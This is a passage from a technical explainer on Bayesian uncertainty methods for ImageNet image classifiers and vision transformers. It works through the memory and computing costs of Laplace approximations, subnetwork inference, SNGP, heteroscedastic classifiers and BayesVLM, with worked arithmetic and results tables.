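# Bayesian uncertainty methods on ImageNet and vision transformers: memory limits, computing time and the choice of method

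## What a Bayesian uncertainty method has to store and compute

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one probability for each class in its training data, for example 0.83 for "tabby cat" and 0.09 for "tiger cat". The largest of these probabilities is the network's confidence. The network computes them using millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and ordinary training searches for one good setting of the weights. A Bayesian method instead keeps a probability distribution over settings, so that differences between the predictions of plausible settings can measure uncertainty.

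Researchers developed many of these methods on small networks and datasets. ImageNet, the standard benchmark for image classification, has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, and the networks that do well on it have tens or hundreds of millions of weights. At that size, some textbook methods no longer fit in memory and others take many times as long as ordinary training. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) argue at length for Bayesian deep learning in *Position*, but name scalability as the main obstacle to its wide use.

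### Why confidence can be wrong

A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so about 80 of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the deep networks of the time were badly calibrated, usually because they were overconfident. On ImageNet, the confidence of a 152-layer network differed from its accuracy by an average of 5.48 percentage points.

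Their explanation starts from the training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. Once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, only higher confidence can lower the loss. Training therefore keeps raising confidence, and the network is also more confident on new images, which it often gets wrong. In one run on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, the test error fell from 29% to 27% late in training while the test loss got worse.

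*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) reported that the most recent models at the time, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that a later generation was underconfident. For example, ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with design ideas from transformers, got 86.2% of ImageNet images right but had a calibration error of 0.094, against 0.038 for an older vision transformer with 81.8% accuracy. A method that only lowers confidence makes calibration worse for a network like ConvNeXt, so adding uncertainty is not by itself a reason to choose a method.

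Temperature scaling divides a trained network's outputs by one number fitted on held-out images, which corrects much of the network's average overconfidence or underconfidence. Because it applies the same number to every image, it cannot identify the images for which the training data does not determine the answer, which is what people use Bayesian methods for.

### A distribution over weights

Write θ for the full set of P weights and D for the training data. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior, the probability distribution over weights after seeing the data:

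p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) · p(θ) / p(D)

The prior p(θ) encodes how plausible each setting is before any data are seen. It is usually a Gaussian centred on zero or, as Kim and Hospedales (2023) recommend in *BayesDLL* for large vision transformers, on weights from earlier training. The likelihood p(D | θ) measures how well a setting explains the training labels. Ordinary training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, finds the single most probable setting, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. This is a point estimate, meaning one set of weights with no spread.

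To classify an image x, a Bayesian method averages over the posterior. The exact average is an integral over P dimensions, which nobody can compute for a deep network, so in practice one draws S sets of weights, runs the image through the network with each, and averages the probabilities:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) · Σₛ p(y | x, θₛ)

This average is the posterior predictive. It can be the same whether the sampled networks agree or disagree. For example, if two weight samples both give an image the probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 for two classes, the average is 0.5 and 0.5. If one sample instead gives 0.95 and 0.05 and the other gives 0.05 and 0.95, the average is the same, although each network assigns high probability to a different class.

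Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, separate the two situations with entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the data, is the average entropy of the individual predictions. Epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce, is the total minus the aleatoric part. In both examples the total is 0.69. All of it is aleatoric when the samples agree, but when they contradict each other, 0.20 is aleatoric and 0.49 is epistemic (our arithmetic, with natural logarithms).

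The posterior itself has no usable formula for a deep network, since p(D) is another integral over all the weights. Every practical method therefore replaces it with something simpler:

- The Laplace approximation trains the network as usual and then puts a Gaussian around the point estimate, with a width that depends on the curvature of the loss there.
- Variational inference learns the centre and the width of a Gaussian directly during training.
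- Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network at prediction time and treats each run as a sample.
- Stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo adds noise to the training steps so that the weights wander through the posterior, and keeps snapshots along the way.
- SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) fits a Gaussian to the weights that gradient descent passes through late in training.
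- Deep ensembles train M networks from different random starts and average their predictions.
- Cheaper ensembles let the members share most of their weights.
- Last-layer methods treat only the final classification layer as uncertain.
- Single-pass methods change the output layer, or model the network's internal features, so that one run yields an uncertainty estimate.

Papamarkou and colleagues point out that the Laplace, variational and SWAG approximations describe the posterior only around one solution, while the true posterior has many separate peaks. An ensemble reaches several peaks but does not represent the spread around any of them.

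### Scoring an uncertainty estimate

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts n test predictions into J groups by confidence and compares the average confidence with the accuracy in each group:

ECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ / n) · |accⱼ − confⱼ|

Here nⱼ is the number of predictions in group j. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the training loss computed on test images, and it averages over them without any grouping:

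NLL = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Suppose a network makes ten predictions on a two-class problem. Six have confidence 0.9, and four of those are right. The other four have confidence 0.6, and three of those are right. The first group has an accuracy of 0.67 and a gap of 0.23; the second has an accuracy of 0.75 and a gap of 0.15. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.23 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.20. The NLL is 0.75, and the two wrong answers at confidence 0.9 account for over 60% of it. If the first group's confidence had been 0.67 instead of 0.9, the network's accuracy would still be 7 in 10, but the ECE would fall to 0.06 and the NLL to 0.63.

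ECE does not measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A classifier that assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every image and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero. NLL improves with better separation, but also with higher accuracy, so a lower NLL need not mean better calibration. ECE also depends on how predictions are grouped. Guo and colleagues use 15 groups of equal width in confidence, and Hekler and colleagues use 15 groups with equal numbers of predictions, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

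Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests whether uncertainty is higher on images unlike the training data than on ordinary ones. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) ran this test on ImageNet with two kinds of unfamiliar image. Near images show classes that resemble ImageNet's but aren't among them, and far images come from sets of textures and of wild plants and animals. An ordinary network scored 0.78 on both. The best uncertainty methods in their comparison reached 0.81 on near images and 0.83 on far images, a modest gain.

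### ImageNet and three networks

The commonly used version of ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 1,000 classes. Researchers generally test on the validation images and set some of them aside for tuning. Guo and colleagues set aside half, and Hekler and colleagues set aside a tenth.

Three networks serve as reference points for size. ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, has about 25.6 million weights. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 has 86,567,656, according to the PyTorch software library's documentation page *torchvision.models.vit b 16*, and ViT-L/32 has about 305 million.

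*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which processes an image much as a language model processes a sentence. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector (768 numbers in the Base size, 1,024 in the Large), and adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The sequence also includes one extra vector, the class token. It then passes through a stack of layers with the same structure, 12 in the Base size and 24 in the Large. Each layer has an attention step, in which every patch draws information from every other patch, and a small network that processes each patch separately. After the last layer, a linear classification head computes the 1,000 outputs from the class token.

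The number after the slash is the patch width in pixels. A 224-pixel image gives 196 patches at width 16 and 49 at width 32 (our arithmetic). Smaller patches require much more computation per image with almost the same number of weights, so the weight count alone is a poor guide to how much computation a model needs.

### Where the costs arise

The memory and computing time a Bayesian uncertainty method needs depend mainly on the number of weights P, the number of classes C and the number of training images N. These affect different parts of the work.

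The size of the stored posterior depends on the number of weights, P. A Gaussian over all the weights has a covariance matrix with one entry for every pair of weights. For ResNet-50 that is 25.6 million squared, or 6.6 × 10¹⁴ entries, which take up 2.6 petabytes at 4 bytes each, or 1.3 petabytes if only half of the symmetric matrix is stored (our arithmetic). Duffield and colleagues note that drawing samples from such a Gaussian often takes a number of operations proportional to P³. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a single such calculation on ResNet-50 would take about 190 days (our arithmetic, leaving out constant factors).

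Every method in use avoids this matrix. A mean-field posterior ignores correlations between weights and stores two numbers for each weight, a mean and a variance. *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (2026) gives the same count for conventional Bayesian weights, compared with five complete copies of the network for a five-member ensemble and one copy for Monte Carlo dropout. The table shows how much memory each choice needs for the three networks (our arithmetic, at 4 bytes per number and 10⁹ bytes to the gigabyte).

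| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.10 GB | 0.35 GB | 1.2 GB |
| Mean-field posterior | 0.20 GB | 0.69 GB | 2.4 GB |
| Ten stored copies | 1.0 GB | 3.5 GB | 12 GB |
| Full covariance | 2.6 million GB | 30 million GB | 370 million GB |
| Jacobian of one image, 1,000 classes | 102 GB | 346 GB | 1,220 GB |

The last row depends on C, the number of classes. Instead of sampling weights, some methods replace the network with a linear approximation around the point estimate. They then need the Jacobian, a C-by-P table of how much each output changes with each weight, for every image they classify. For ResNet-50, this table takes about 1 GB per image with ten classes and 102 GB with ImageNet's thousand. The calculation produces a C-by-C covariance over the outputs, which takes another 4 MB per image, or about 1 GB for a batch of 256.

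The size of the finished posterior does not show how much memory training needs. Training with Adam, a common algorithm, stores four numbers per weight: the weight, its gradient and two running averages. Mean-field variational inference trains a centre and a width for each weight, which roughly doubles the total to about 2.8 GB for ViT-B/16 (our arithmetic). Training must also keep the intermediate results of every layer until it computes the gradients, and these grow with the number of images per batch, B, and the number of patches.

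Some methods also need a separate gradient for each image, whereas ordinary training holds only the sum over the batch. The simplest Laplace approximation squares each image's gradient before adding, and the direct way of doing that holds B × P numbers at once. For 128 images and ViT-B/16, that is 44 GB (our arithmetic). Methods that differentiate through the network twice need even more memory. *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that older techniques of this type quickly ran out of memory in experiments with ViT-L/32 and a 43-million-weight ResNet-101.

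The number of training images, N, barely affects storage if a method adds up its contributions image by image. Keeping the Jacobians of all 1.28 million training images would take about 130 petabytes for ResNet-50 (our arithmetic), fifty times as much as the full covariance. N does increase computing time, because every pass over the data takes 1.28 million forward and backward runs. A Laplace approximation needs one such pass after ordinary training. Markov chain methods need more passes than ordinary training does, because successive snapshots resemble one another and only well-separated ones count as fresh samples. Ensembles repeat the whole training run for each member. Hofman and colleagues spent about 3 hours on a single ResNet-50 and about 25 hours on methods with ten members, starting in each case from pretrained weights.

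Prediction time depends mostly on S, or on M for an ensemble. Hofman and colleagues used 100 runs per image for Monte Carlo dropout and for variational weights, and ten for ensembles. One run of ViT-B/16 takes 17.56 billion operations according to PyTorch, so 100 runs take 1.76 trillion per image. This computation is repeated for every new image, whereas training is done once. Last-layer methods avoid most of it because they run the body of the network once per image and sample only the small final layer.

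How much a memory requirement matters depends on where the data must be stored. A graphics processor (GPU) computes on numbers in its own fast memory, which is 40 or 80 GB on Nvidia's widely used A100. Disk space is cheap and runs to terabytes, but the GPU must load numbers from disk before it can compute on them. A hundred stored samples of ViT-B/16 fill 35 GB of disk, yet at prediction time the GPU needs only one of them at a time, about 0.35 GB, though loading them takes time. By contrast, a mean-field posterior for ViT-L/32 is a 2.4 GB file, but building it from the separate gradients of 128 images takes 156 GB of GPU memory, about twice what the larger A100 has. Using 16 images per batch reduces this to about 20 GB (our arithmetic), but the pass over ImageNet then takes eight times as many steps.

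## Laplace approximation on ImageNet: why only the last layer is usually treated

The Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian around the weights of a trained network. It needs no retraining, so it can be applied to a downloaded network, which makes it an obvious candidate for ImageNet. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi et al., 2021) reviewed the variants of the method and introduced a software library for them, which by default treats only the last layer as uncertain. On ImageNet there is little alternative, partly because of storage limits.

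### From a trained network to a Gaussian

Ordinary training with weight decay minimises the loss

L(θ) = −Σₙ log p(yₙ | xₙ, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ‖²

The sum runs over the N training images. The second term is the weight decay, and apart from a constant it equals minus the logarithm of a Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ. L is therefore minus the logarithm of the posterior, again apart from a constant, and its minimum θ* is the point estimate. At the minimum the slope of L is zero, so close by only the curvature matters:

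L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

H is the P-by-P matrix of second derivatives of L. Exponentiating the negative of this expression gives the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹. It is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where the loss is flat. In practice, training stops somewhat short of the exact minimum, and the approximation does not account for this.

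A model with a single weight θ shows how the width of the Laplace approximation arises. Suppose it assigns every image the probability 1/(1 + e^−θ) of being a cat, and 80 of 100 training images are cats. Without a prior, the best θ is 1.39. Each image adds p(1 − p) = 0.16 to the curvature, for a total of 16, so the variance is 1/16 and the standard deviation is 0.25. Changing θ by one standard deviation moves the probability of "cat" from 0.80 to 0.76 or 0.84. With 400 images in the same proportion, the standard deviation halves.

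For a deep network the curvature of the training loss has two parts. Write Jₙ for the Jacobian of image n and pₙ for its vector of predicted probabilities. One part is

G = Σₙ Jₙᵀ Λₙ Jₙ, with Λₙ = diag(pₙ) − pₙpₙᵀ

and this is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN). The other part contains the second derivatives of the network's outputs, multiplied by the prediction errors. Laplace methods normally drop it. It is expensive, and it can make the curvature negative in some directions, which would mean a negative variance. The GGN cannot be negative in any direction, so G + λI always has an inverse and always yields a proper Gaussian. Dropping the other part amounts to replacing the network with its straight-line approximation around θ*, a replacement that matters again at prediction time.

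The user still has to choose λ, because the value that worked well for training may give a poor posterior. They can compare several values on held-out images. Daxberger and colleagues prefer the λ that maximises the Laplace estimate of p(D), the probability of the training data. This method needs no held-out images.

### How far the covariance shrinks

Every usable version stores less than the full covariance. A diagonal version keeps one variance per weight. Kronecker factors keep some of the correlations. For one image, the gradient of a linear layer's weights is the product of two vectors, the layer's input u and the gradient v at its output. The layer's block of the GGN is then a sum of terms (uuᵀ) ⊗ (vvᵀ), where the symbol ⊗ means that each entry of the first matrix is multiplied by a whole copy of the second. The approximation replaces the average of these products with the product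 of two averages:

G_layer ≈ N · (U ⊗ V), where U is the average of uuᵀ and V the average of vvᵀ

A layer with a inputs and b outputs then needs a² + b² numbers instead of (ab)². In ViT-B/16, the first layer of each patch-processing network has 769 inputs, counting a constant input for the bias, and 3,072 outputs. Its full block would take 22 TB, while its two factors take 40 MB (our arithmetic). The approximation would be exact if u and v were statistically independent, but they are not. It also ignores all correlations between layers.

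The table compares the versions. All figures are our arithmetic, at 4 bytes per number.

| What the covariance covers | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, full | 2.6 million GB | 30 million GB |
| Last layer, full | 17,000 GB | 2,400 GB |
| 30,000 chosen weights, full | 3.6 GB | 3.6 GB |
| All layers, Kronecker factors | 0.62 GB | 1.3 GB |
| All weights, diagonal | 0.10 GB | 0.35 GB |
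| Last layer, Kronecker factors | 0.021 GB | 0.006 GB |
| Last layer, diagonal | 0.008 GB | 0.003 GB |

On ImageNet, even the last layer has too many weights for a full covariance matrix. ViT-B/16 feeds 768 features and a constant into 1,000 outputs, which makes 769,000 weights and a covariance with 5.9 × 10¹¹ entries. ResNet-50 has 2,048 final features and so 2,049,000 last-layer weights. These counts are large mainly because ImageNet has 1,000 classes. A network with 512 final features and ten classes has 5,130 last-layer weights, and their full covariance takes about 105 MB. Researchers can therefore use a full last-layer covariance on small image datasets, and the version that held up best on corrupted images in tests by Daxberger and colleagues used one.

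Kronecker factors for all of ViT-B/16 take 1.3 GB, about four times the memory of the network itself, and fit on any modern GPU. Each of the 12 blocks needs 109 MB: 24 MB for the matrix that produces the three sets of vectors used in attention, 5 MB for the attention output layer and 40 MB for each of the two layers of the patch-processing network. The 12 blocks together take 1.30 GB, and the patch layer and classification head add 11 MB. Software that stores the matrix for the attention vectors as three separate matrices needs 1.2 GB in total instead. A diagonal approximation covers the position vectors and normalisation layers in under 1 MB.

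A diagonal approximation is even smaller, but Daxberger and colleagues advise against it. On MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, three datasets of small images in ten classes, diagonal versions did significantly worse than Kronecker-factored ones. For the last layer, a diagonal approximation would also save almost no memory.

### What stops the whole-network version

If 1.3 GB fits in memory, neither memory nor inversion explains why people seldom use Kronecker factors for a whole network on ImageNet. The inverse of U ⊗ V is U⁻¹ ⊗ V⁻¹, so the computer inverts only the small matrices, the largest of which has 3,073 rows. For all of ViT-B/16 this takes just under 10¹² operations, leaving out constant factors. Inverting the full covariance of the last layer alone would take about 500,000 times as many (our arithmetic). Adding the prior gives U ⊗ V + λI, which is no longer a Kronecker product.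 It can still be inverted exactly by splitting each factor into eigenvectors and eigenvalues, and the number of operations stays of the same order.

Computing the factors is harder. U requires only the inputs to each layer, which a forward run produces anyway. V depends on how each of the 1,000 outputs responds to the layer, and the exact calculation runs backwards through the network once per output. For 1.28 million images that makes 1.28 billion backward runs, equivalent to 1,000 passes over the training set. Computing the gradients for all 1,000 outputs at once saves time but not memory. At the widest point of ViT-B/16 the gradients for one image fill 197 × 3,072 × 1,000 numbers, or 2.4 GB, so a batch of 32 images would take 77 GB (our arithmetic).

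One can avoid this because, with the usual classification loss, the GGN equals the Fisher information matrix, which can be estimated by drawing a label at random from the network's predicted probabilities and computing a single gradient for it. This takes one backward pass per image, about as much computation as one epoch of training, and the estimate is right on average. Using the true training label instead of the random one gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher. In tests by Daxberger and colleagues, the empirical Fisher tended to do better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, while the GGN did better on ordinary test images.

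Prediction has no equally cheap way out. The simplest approach draws S sets of weights from the Gaussian and runs the network with each. Memory is no problem, but the predictions can be poor. The GGN describes the curvature of the straight-line approximation, and a sampled set of weights that would be fine for that approximation can be a bad one for the real, curved network. The usual remedy is to predict with the approximation itself:

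f_lin(x, θ) = f(x, θ*) + J(x)(θ − θ*)

Here f(x, θ*) is the network's ordinary output for the image x. Because f_lin is linear in the weights, a Gaussian over weights becomes a Gaussian over the 1,000 outputs, with covariance

J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ

where Σ is the covariance of the weights. This formula needs the Jacobian J(x), which for one image takes 102 GB with ResNet-50 and 346 GB with ViT-B/16, more than an 80 GB GPU can hold.

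*Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) notes that a textbook implementation needs the Jacobian twice, once to build the GGN and once for every new prediction, and that computing it takes either C backward runs or P forward runs. The random-label estimate helps only with the GGN. Kronecker factors partly ease the memory limit. They treat layers as independent, so the output covariance is a sum over layers and can be computed one layer at a time. For ViT-B/16, the largest part of the Jacobian held in memory at once is then about 9.4 GB per image (our arithmetic). But each prediction still needs 1,000 backward runs. Even if each took no more operations than a forward run, together they would take 17.6 trillion operations per image, ten times as many as 100 runs of Monte Carlo dropout.

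Sampling avoids computing the full Jacobian J(x). If δ is one random draw of θ − θ*, computing the product J(x)δ takes about as much computation as a forward pass. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) built its method on such products, and this approach later made a posterior over a full Swin transformer possible.

On the small datasets, Daxberger and colleagues found that applying the approximation only to a trained network's last layer usually gave better predictions than applying it to all the weights. The whole-network version underfitted, meaning that its averaged predictions matched even the training data less well. This evidence comes from networks much smaller than ViT-B/16, but it weakens the case for running 1,000 backward passes per image.

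### A small set of chosen weights

In *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference*, Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues (2020) proposed a compromise that keeps a full covariance for a few weights anywhere in the network and fixes all the others at their trained values. Because pruning can remove many weights with little loss of accuracy, they reasoned that a small part of the network might also account for most of the uncertainty. Their method doesn't prune the fixed weights, but still uses them in every prediction, without variance.

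The method aims to keep the weights that minimise the Wasserstein distance between the reduced and full Gaussian posteriors. If both Gaussians are diagonal, the squared distance is the sum of the variances that the method sets to zero, so the best choice is to keep the weights with the largest variances. Daxberger and colleagues therefore use a diagonal approximation to select the weights and a full covariance for the posterior over those weights. They found that the diagonal approximation did much less harm in the selection than in the posterior itself. They also scale λ by the fraction of weights kept, so that the predicted variances stay at about the right size.

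For k chosen weights, the memory for the covariance matrix grows as k² and the time for inversion as k³. The subnetworks tested held less than 1% of the weights, but 1% of ViT-B/16 is 866,000 weights, whose covariance would take 3 TB. An 80 GB GPU can hold the covariance of at most about 141,000 weights, or 0.16% of the network, with no room for anything else (our arithmetic).

Recent work remains well below that scale. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) tests ways of choosing which weights to treat, using CIFAR-10 networks of up to 110 layers and one 80 GB GPU per run. It considers at most 30,000 candidate weights, whose matrix takes 3.6 GB. One of its set-ups has two classes and a single output, so each image's Jacobian has one row, compared with 1,000 for ImageNet.

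Using only 30,000 weights shrinks the Jacobian to 120 MB per image on ImageNet (our arithmetic), but barely reduces the time needed to compute it. If the chosen weights lie in early layers, each image still needs 1,000 backward passes through almost the entire network, one for each output. Choosing the weights also requires a variance for every weight in the network, which takes a pass over the training set.

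### Why the last layer is different

The last layer is the only part of the network whose Jacobian needs no computation beyond the forward pass. Let φ(x) be the features that reach the classification head, including the constant, and let d be their number. The outputs are Wφ(x), where W is the matrix of last-layer weights. Each output depends only on its own row of W, and its derivative with respect to that row is φ(x). Because the outputs are linear in W, the linear approximation is exact and the GGN is the exact curvature. There is therefore no gap between the real network and its approximation, whereas that gap spoils sampling when the whole network is treated.

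Computing the factors is just as easy. U is the average of φφᵀ, and V is the average of Λₙ, which depends only on the predicted probabilities, so one pass of forward runs over the training set suffices. Leaving the prior aside, the covariance of an image's outputs is then

(1/N) · (φᵀ U⁻¹ φ) · V⁻¹

The middle part is a single number for each image. For ViT-B/16, computing it takes about 590,000 multiplications, compared with 17.56 billion operations for the forward pass before it (our arithmetic).

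The number φᵀU⁻¹φ is large when an image's features point in a direction that few training images share. Suppose a two-class model has only two features. A thousand training images have the features (1, 0) and ten have (0, 1). Each image adds 0.1 to the curvature in its own direction, and λ is 1, so the curvature is 101 in the first direction and 2 in the second. The output for a new image has a standard deviation of 0.10 if its features are (1, 0) and 0.71 if they are (0, 1). If the output is 2 in each case, the network gives a probability of 0.88. Within one standard deviation, the probability ranges from 0.87 to 0.89 for the familiar image and from 0.78 to 0.94 for the unfamiliar one.

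Because V⁻¹ in the formula is the same for every image, the method can only raise or lower the uncertainty of all of an image's outputs together. It cannot add uncertainty between two dog breeds for one image and between two kinds of truck for the next. Its effect is close to that of a temperature that varies from image to image.

That may explain why, in the results of Daxberger and colleagues, the default last-layer Laplace approximation reduced overconfidence but left the ranking of images by uncertainty almost unchanged. On images unlike the training data, it lowered the average confidence of their CIFAR-10 network from 76% to 69%. AUROC for telling these images from ordinary ones rose only from 0.921 to 0.922, well within the variation between runs, while a deep ensemble reached 0.940. The last-layer method needed almost no more time or memory than the original network, whereas the deep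 ensemble, variational inference and a Markov chain method each took two to five times as long.

### Output layers that do not grow with the number of classes

Last-layer Laplace depends on the trained network's features. In feature collapse, the network maps an unfamiliar image to the same features as a familiar one, so φᵀU⁻¹φ is small and the method cannot distinguish the two images. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), which makes two changes to a network before training.

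One change is spectral normalisation, a cap on how much each layer can stretch its input. In a network with skip connections, where each block adds its result to its own input, a tight cap guarantees that different images keep different features. The other change replaces the classification head with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. An exact Gaussian process compares every pair of training images, and for ImageNet that table would take 6.6 TB (our arithmetic). SNGP instead passes the features h through a fixed random layer,

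Φ(x) = √(2σ²/m) · cos(−Rh(x) + b)

where the entries of R and b are random numbers that never change, σ sets the overall scale, and m is 1,024. Products of these random features approximate the Gaussian process's measure of similarity between images. The 1,000 outputs are ordinary linear functions of Φ, and their weights get a Laplace approximation.

So far this has the same problem as any last layer. With 1,024 random features and 1,000 classes, the full covariance would take 4.2 TB. Ignoring correlations between classes leaves one 1,024-by-1,024 matrix per class, 4.2 GB in total. For ImageNet, Liu and colleagues went further and used a single matrix for all classes, which takes 4.2 MB (our arithmetic):

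Σ⁻¹ = I + Σₙ pₙ*(1 − pₙ*) ΦₙΦₙᵀ

Here pₙ* is the largest predicted probability for image n. The number of classes no longer appears in the formula. For each prediction, the method computes the variance ΦᵀΣΦ, which takes about a million multiplications, and uses it for every class.

Liu and colleagues describe the shared matrix as an upper bound on the covariances of the separate classes, but it is a lower bound. For an image with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, p*(1 − p*) is 0.09, while the same product is 0.0475 for each of the other two classes. The shared matrix therefore has the largest curvature and the smallest variance of any class. Liu and colleagues tune σ on held-out images, which can make up for much of this difference.

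SNGP was tested on ImageNet with ResNet-50, and the results are averaged over ten training runs. The last column shows results on ImageNet-C, a copy of the validation images with artificial noise, blur and other damage.

| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | ECE, damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.2% | 0.032 | 0.939 | 0.103 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 76.4% | 0.079 | 0.96 | 0.074 |
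| Gaussian process layer only | 76.0% | 0.017 | 0.93 | 0.049 |
| SNGP | 76.1% | 0.013 | 0.93 | 0.045 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 76.6% | 0.026 | 0.919 | 0.046 |
| Deep ensemble | 77.9% | 0.017 | 0.857 | 0.047 |

With a single network, SNGP had a lower calibration error than the ensemble. Nearly all of the gain came from the output layer, since spectral normalisation on its own more than doubled the error on clean images. NLL fell only from 0.939 to 0.93, much less than with the ensemble. On CIFAR-100, SNGP had cut NLL from 0.941 to 0.761, so much of the benefit did not carry over to ImageNet. The comparison also lacks a ResNet-50 with temperature scaling. Liu and colleagues say that σ works much like a temperature, so some unknown part of the improvement may come from tuning one number on held-out data.

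These results date from a time when a typical ImageNet network was overconfident, and many newer ones are not. Spectral normalisation is also awkward to add to a large pretrained transformer. When Liu and colleagues applied SNGP to the language model BERT, they left spectral normalisation out of the transformer layers because the pretrained features already preserved distances well and further constraints might have done harm.

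Heteroscedastic classifiers model label noise, such as disagreement between annotators about ambiguous photographs, which labelling more images does not remove. They add random noise to the outputs, with a covariance that the network predicts for each image. The weights stay a point estimate, so the method measures aleatoric uncertainty and has no posterior. It has the same scaling problem as last-layer Laplace, because a covariance over C outputs has C² entries and even a compressed version needs extra weights in proportion to d × C.

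Collier, Jenatton and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scaling Heteroscedastic Classifiers*, reported that the best earlier method, HET, did not fit in memory for ViT-L/32 on JFT-4B, a Google dataset with 29,593 classes, even on a machine with 128 processor cores. Their replacement, HET-XL, adds the noise to the d features instead and lets the existing classification head carry it through to the outputs:

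softmax(W(φ(x) + ε(x))), averaged over random draws of ε(x)

The noise is still correlated across classes because W mixes it, but the method doesn't store a covariance over classes. The number of extra weights grows with d² and no longer depends on C. On ImageNet-21k, a larger relative of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, HET added 88% to the 102.9 million weights of a ResNet-152, and HET-XL added 8%. HET-XL also improved accuracy over the plain network by 2.4%, compared with 1.4% for HET.

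HET-XL's saving in extra weights depends on having many more classes (C) than features (d), but ordinary ImageNet has only 1,000 classes. ViT-B/16 has 768 features, so d² is only about a quarter smaller than d × C. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, which makes d² about twice as large as d × C, so HET-XL would need more extra weights than the method it replaced (our arithmetic, from the leading terms).

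### Projection layers in vision-language models

Models such as CLIP have no classification head. One network encodes the image, another encodes a sentence such as "a photo of a tabby cat", and a final matrix in each maps the result into a shared space. The model picks the class whose sentence vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. The list of classes can change between tasks, so a posterior over the weights of 1,000 fixed outputs makes no sense.

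*Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (Baumann, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces BayesVLM, which applies a Laplace approximation with Kronecker factors to the two projection matrices. Both encoders stay at their trained values because they have too many weights to treat this way. OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 has 768-dimensional image features, 512-dimensional text features and a 512-dimensional shared space, so all four factors together take about 5.5 MB by our calculation.

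CLIP's training loss is another obstacle because the derivation of the posterior assumes independent examples, whereas CLIP learns by matching each image to the right sentence among thousands in the same batch. Baumann and colleagues split the loss into one model for images, with the sentences held fixed, and another for sentences, with the images held fixed. This ignores the correlation between the two projections. They measured the neglected part of the curvature and found that it was moderate but not negligible.

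They also could not process the whole training set of about 400 million pairs, so they used ten batches, or 327,000 image-text pairs, and multiplied the result by a constant to account for the missing data. They chose the constant that gave the best NLL on the ImageNet validation images. Ten batches appear to be enough, since the overall size of the curvature stabilized quickly as they added data. To combine the factors with the prior, they added √λ to the diagonal of each one. Multiplying this out produces extra positive terms, so their posterior is slightly narrower than the exact calculation would give.

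On seven classification datasets, the average ECE was 0.062 for the original ViT-B/32 model, 0.038 after temperature scaling and 0.023 for BayesVLM (our averages of the reported results). On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, they were 0.052, 0.048 and 0.018. Accuracy barely changed. BayesVLM added under 5% to the running time of this model and under 1% to that of much larger ones.

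On NLL, however, BayesVLM did no better on average than temperature scaling, which fits a single number. Both averaged 1.02 over the seven datasets, compared with 1.09 for the original model. The temperature was fitted on ImageNet and then applied to other datasets, which is harder than the usual case of fitting and testing on the same kind of image. BayesVLM's lower ECE may therefore reflect an adjustment that transfers better between datasets, which a test on ImageNet alone would not show.

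For Google's SigLIP, whose training data are private, Baumann and colleagues estimated the factors from a public substitute, LAION-400M, and reported competitive results. To test the effect of using a substitute, they also used another public dataset, CC12M, to re-estimate the factors of the OpenCLIP model, which was trained on LAION-400M. The results were mostly as good, though ECE rose from 0.021 to 0.039 on SUN397, a dataset of scenes. The two projection matrices hold about 655,000 of the model's roughly 151 million weights (our arithmetic), and the method treats the rest as fixed.

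## Sampling a full-network posterior for a Swin transformer without storing its covariance

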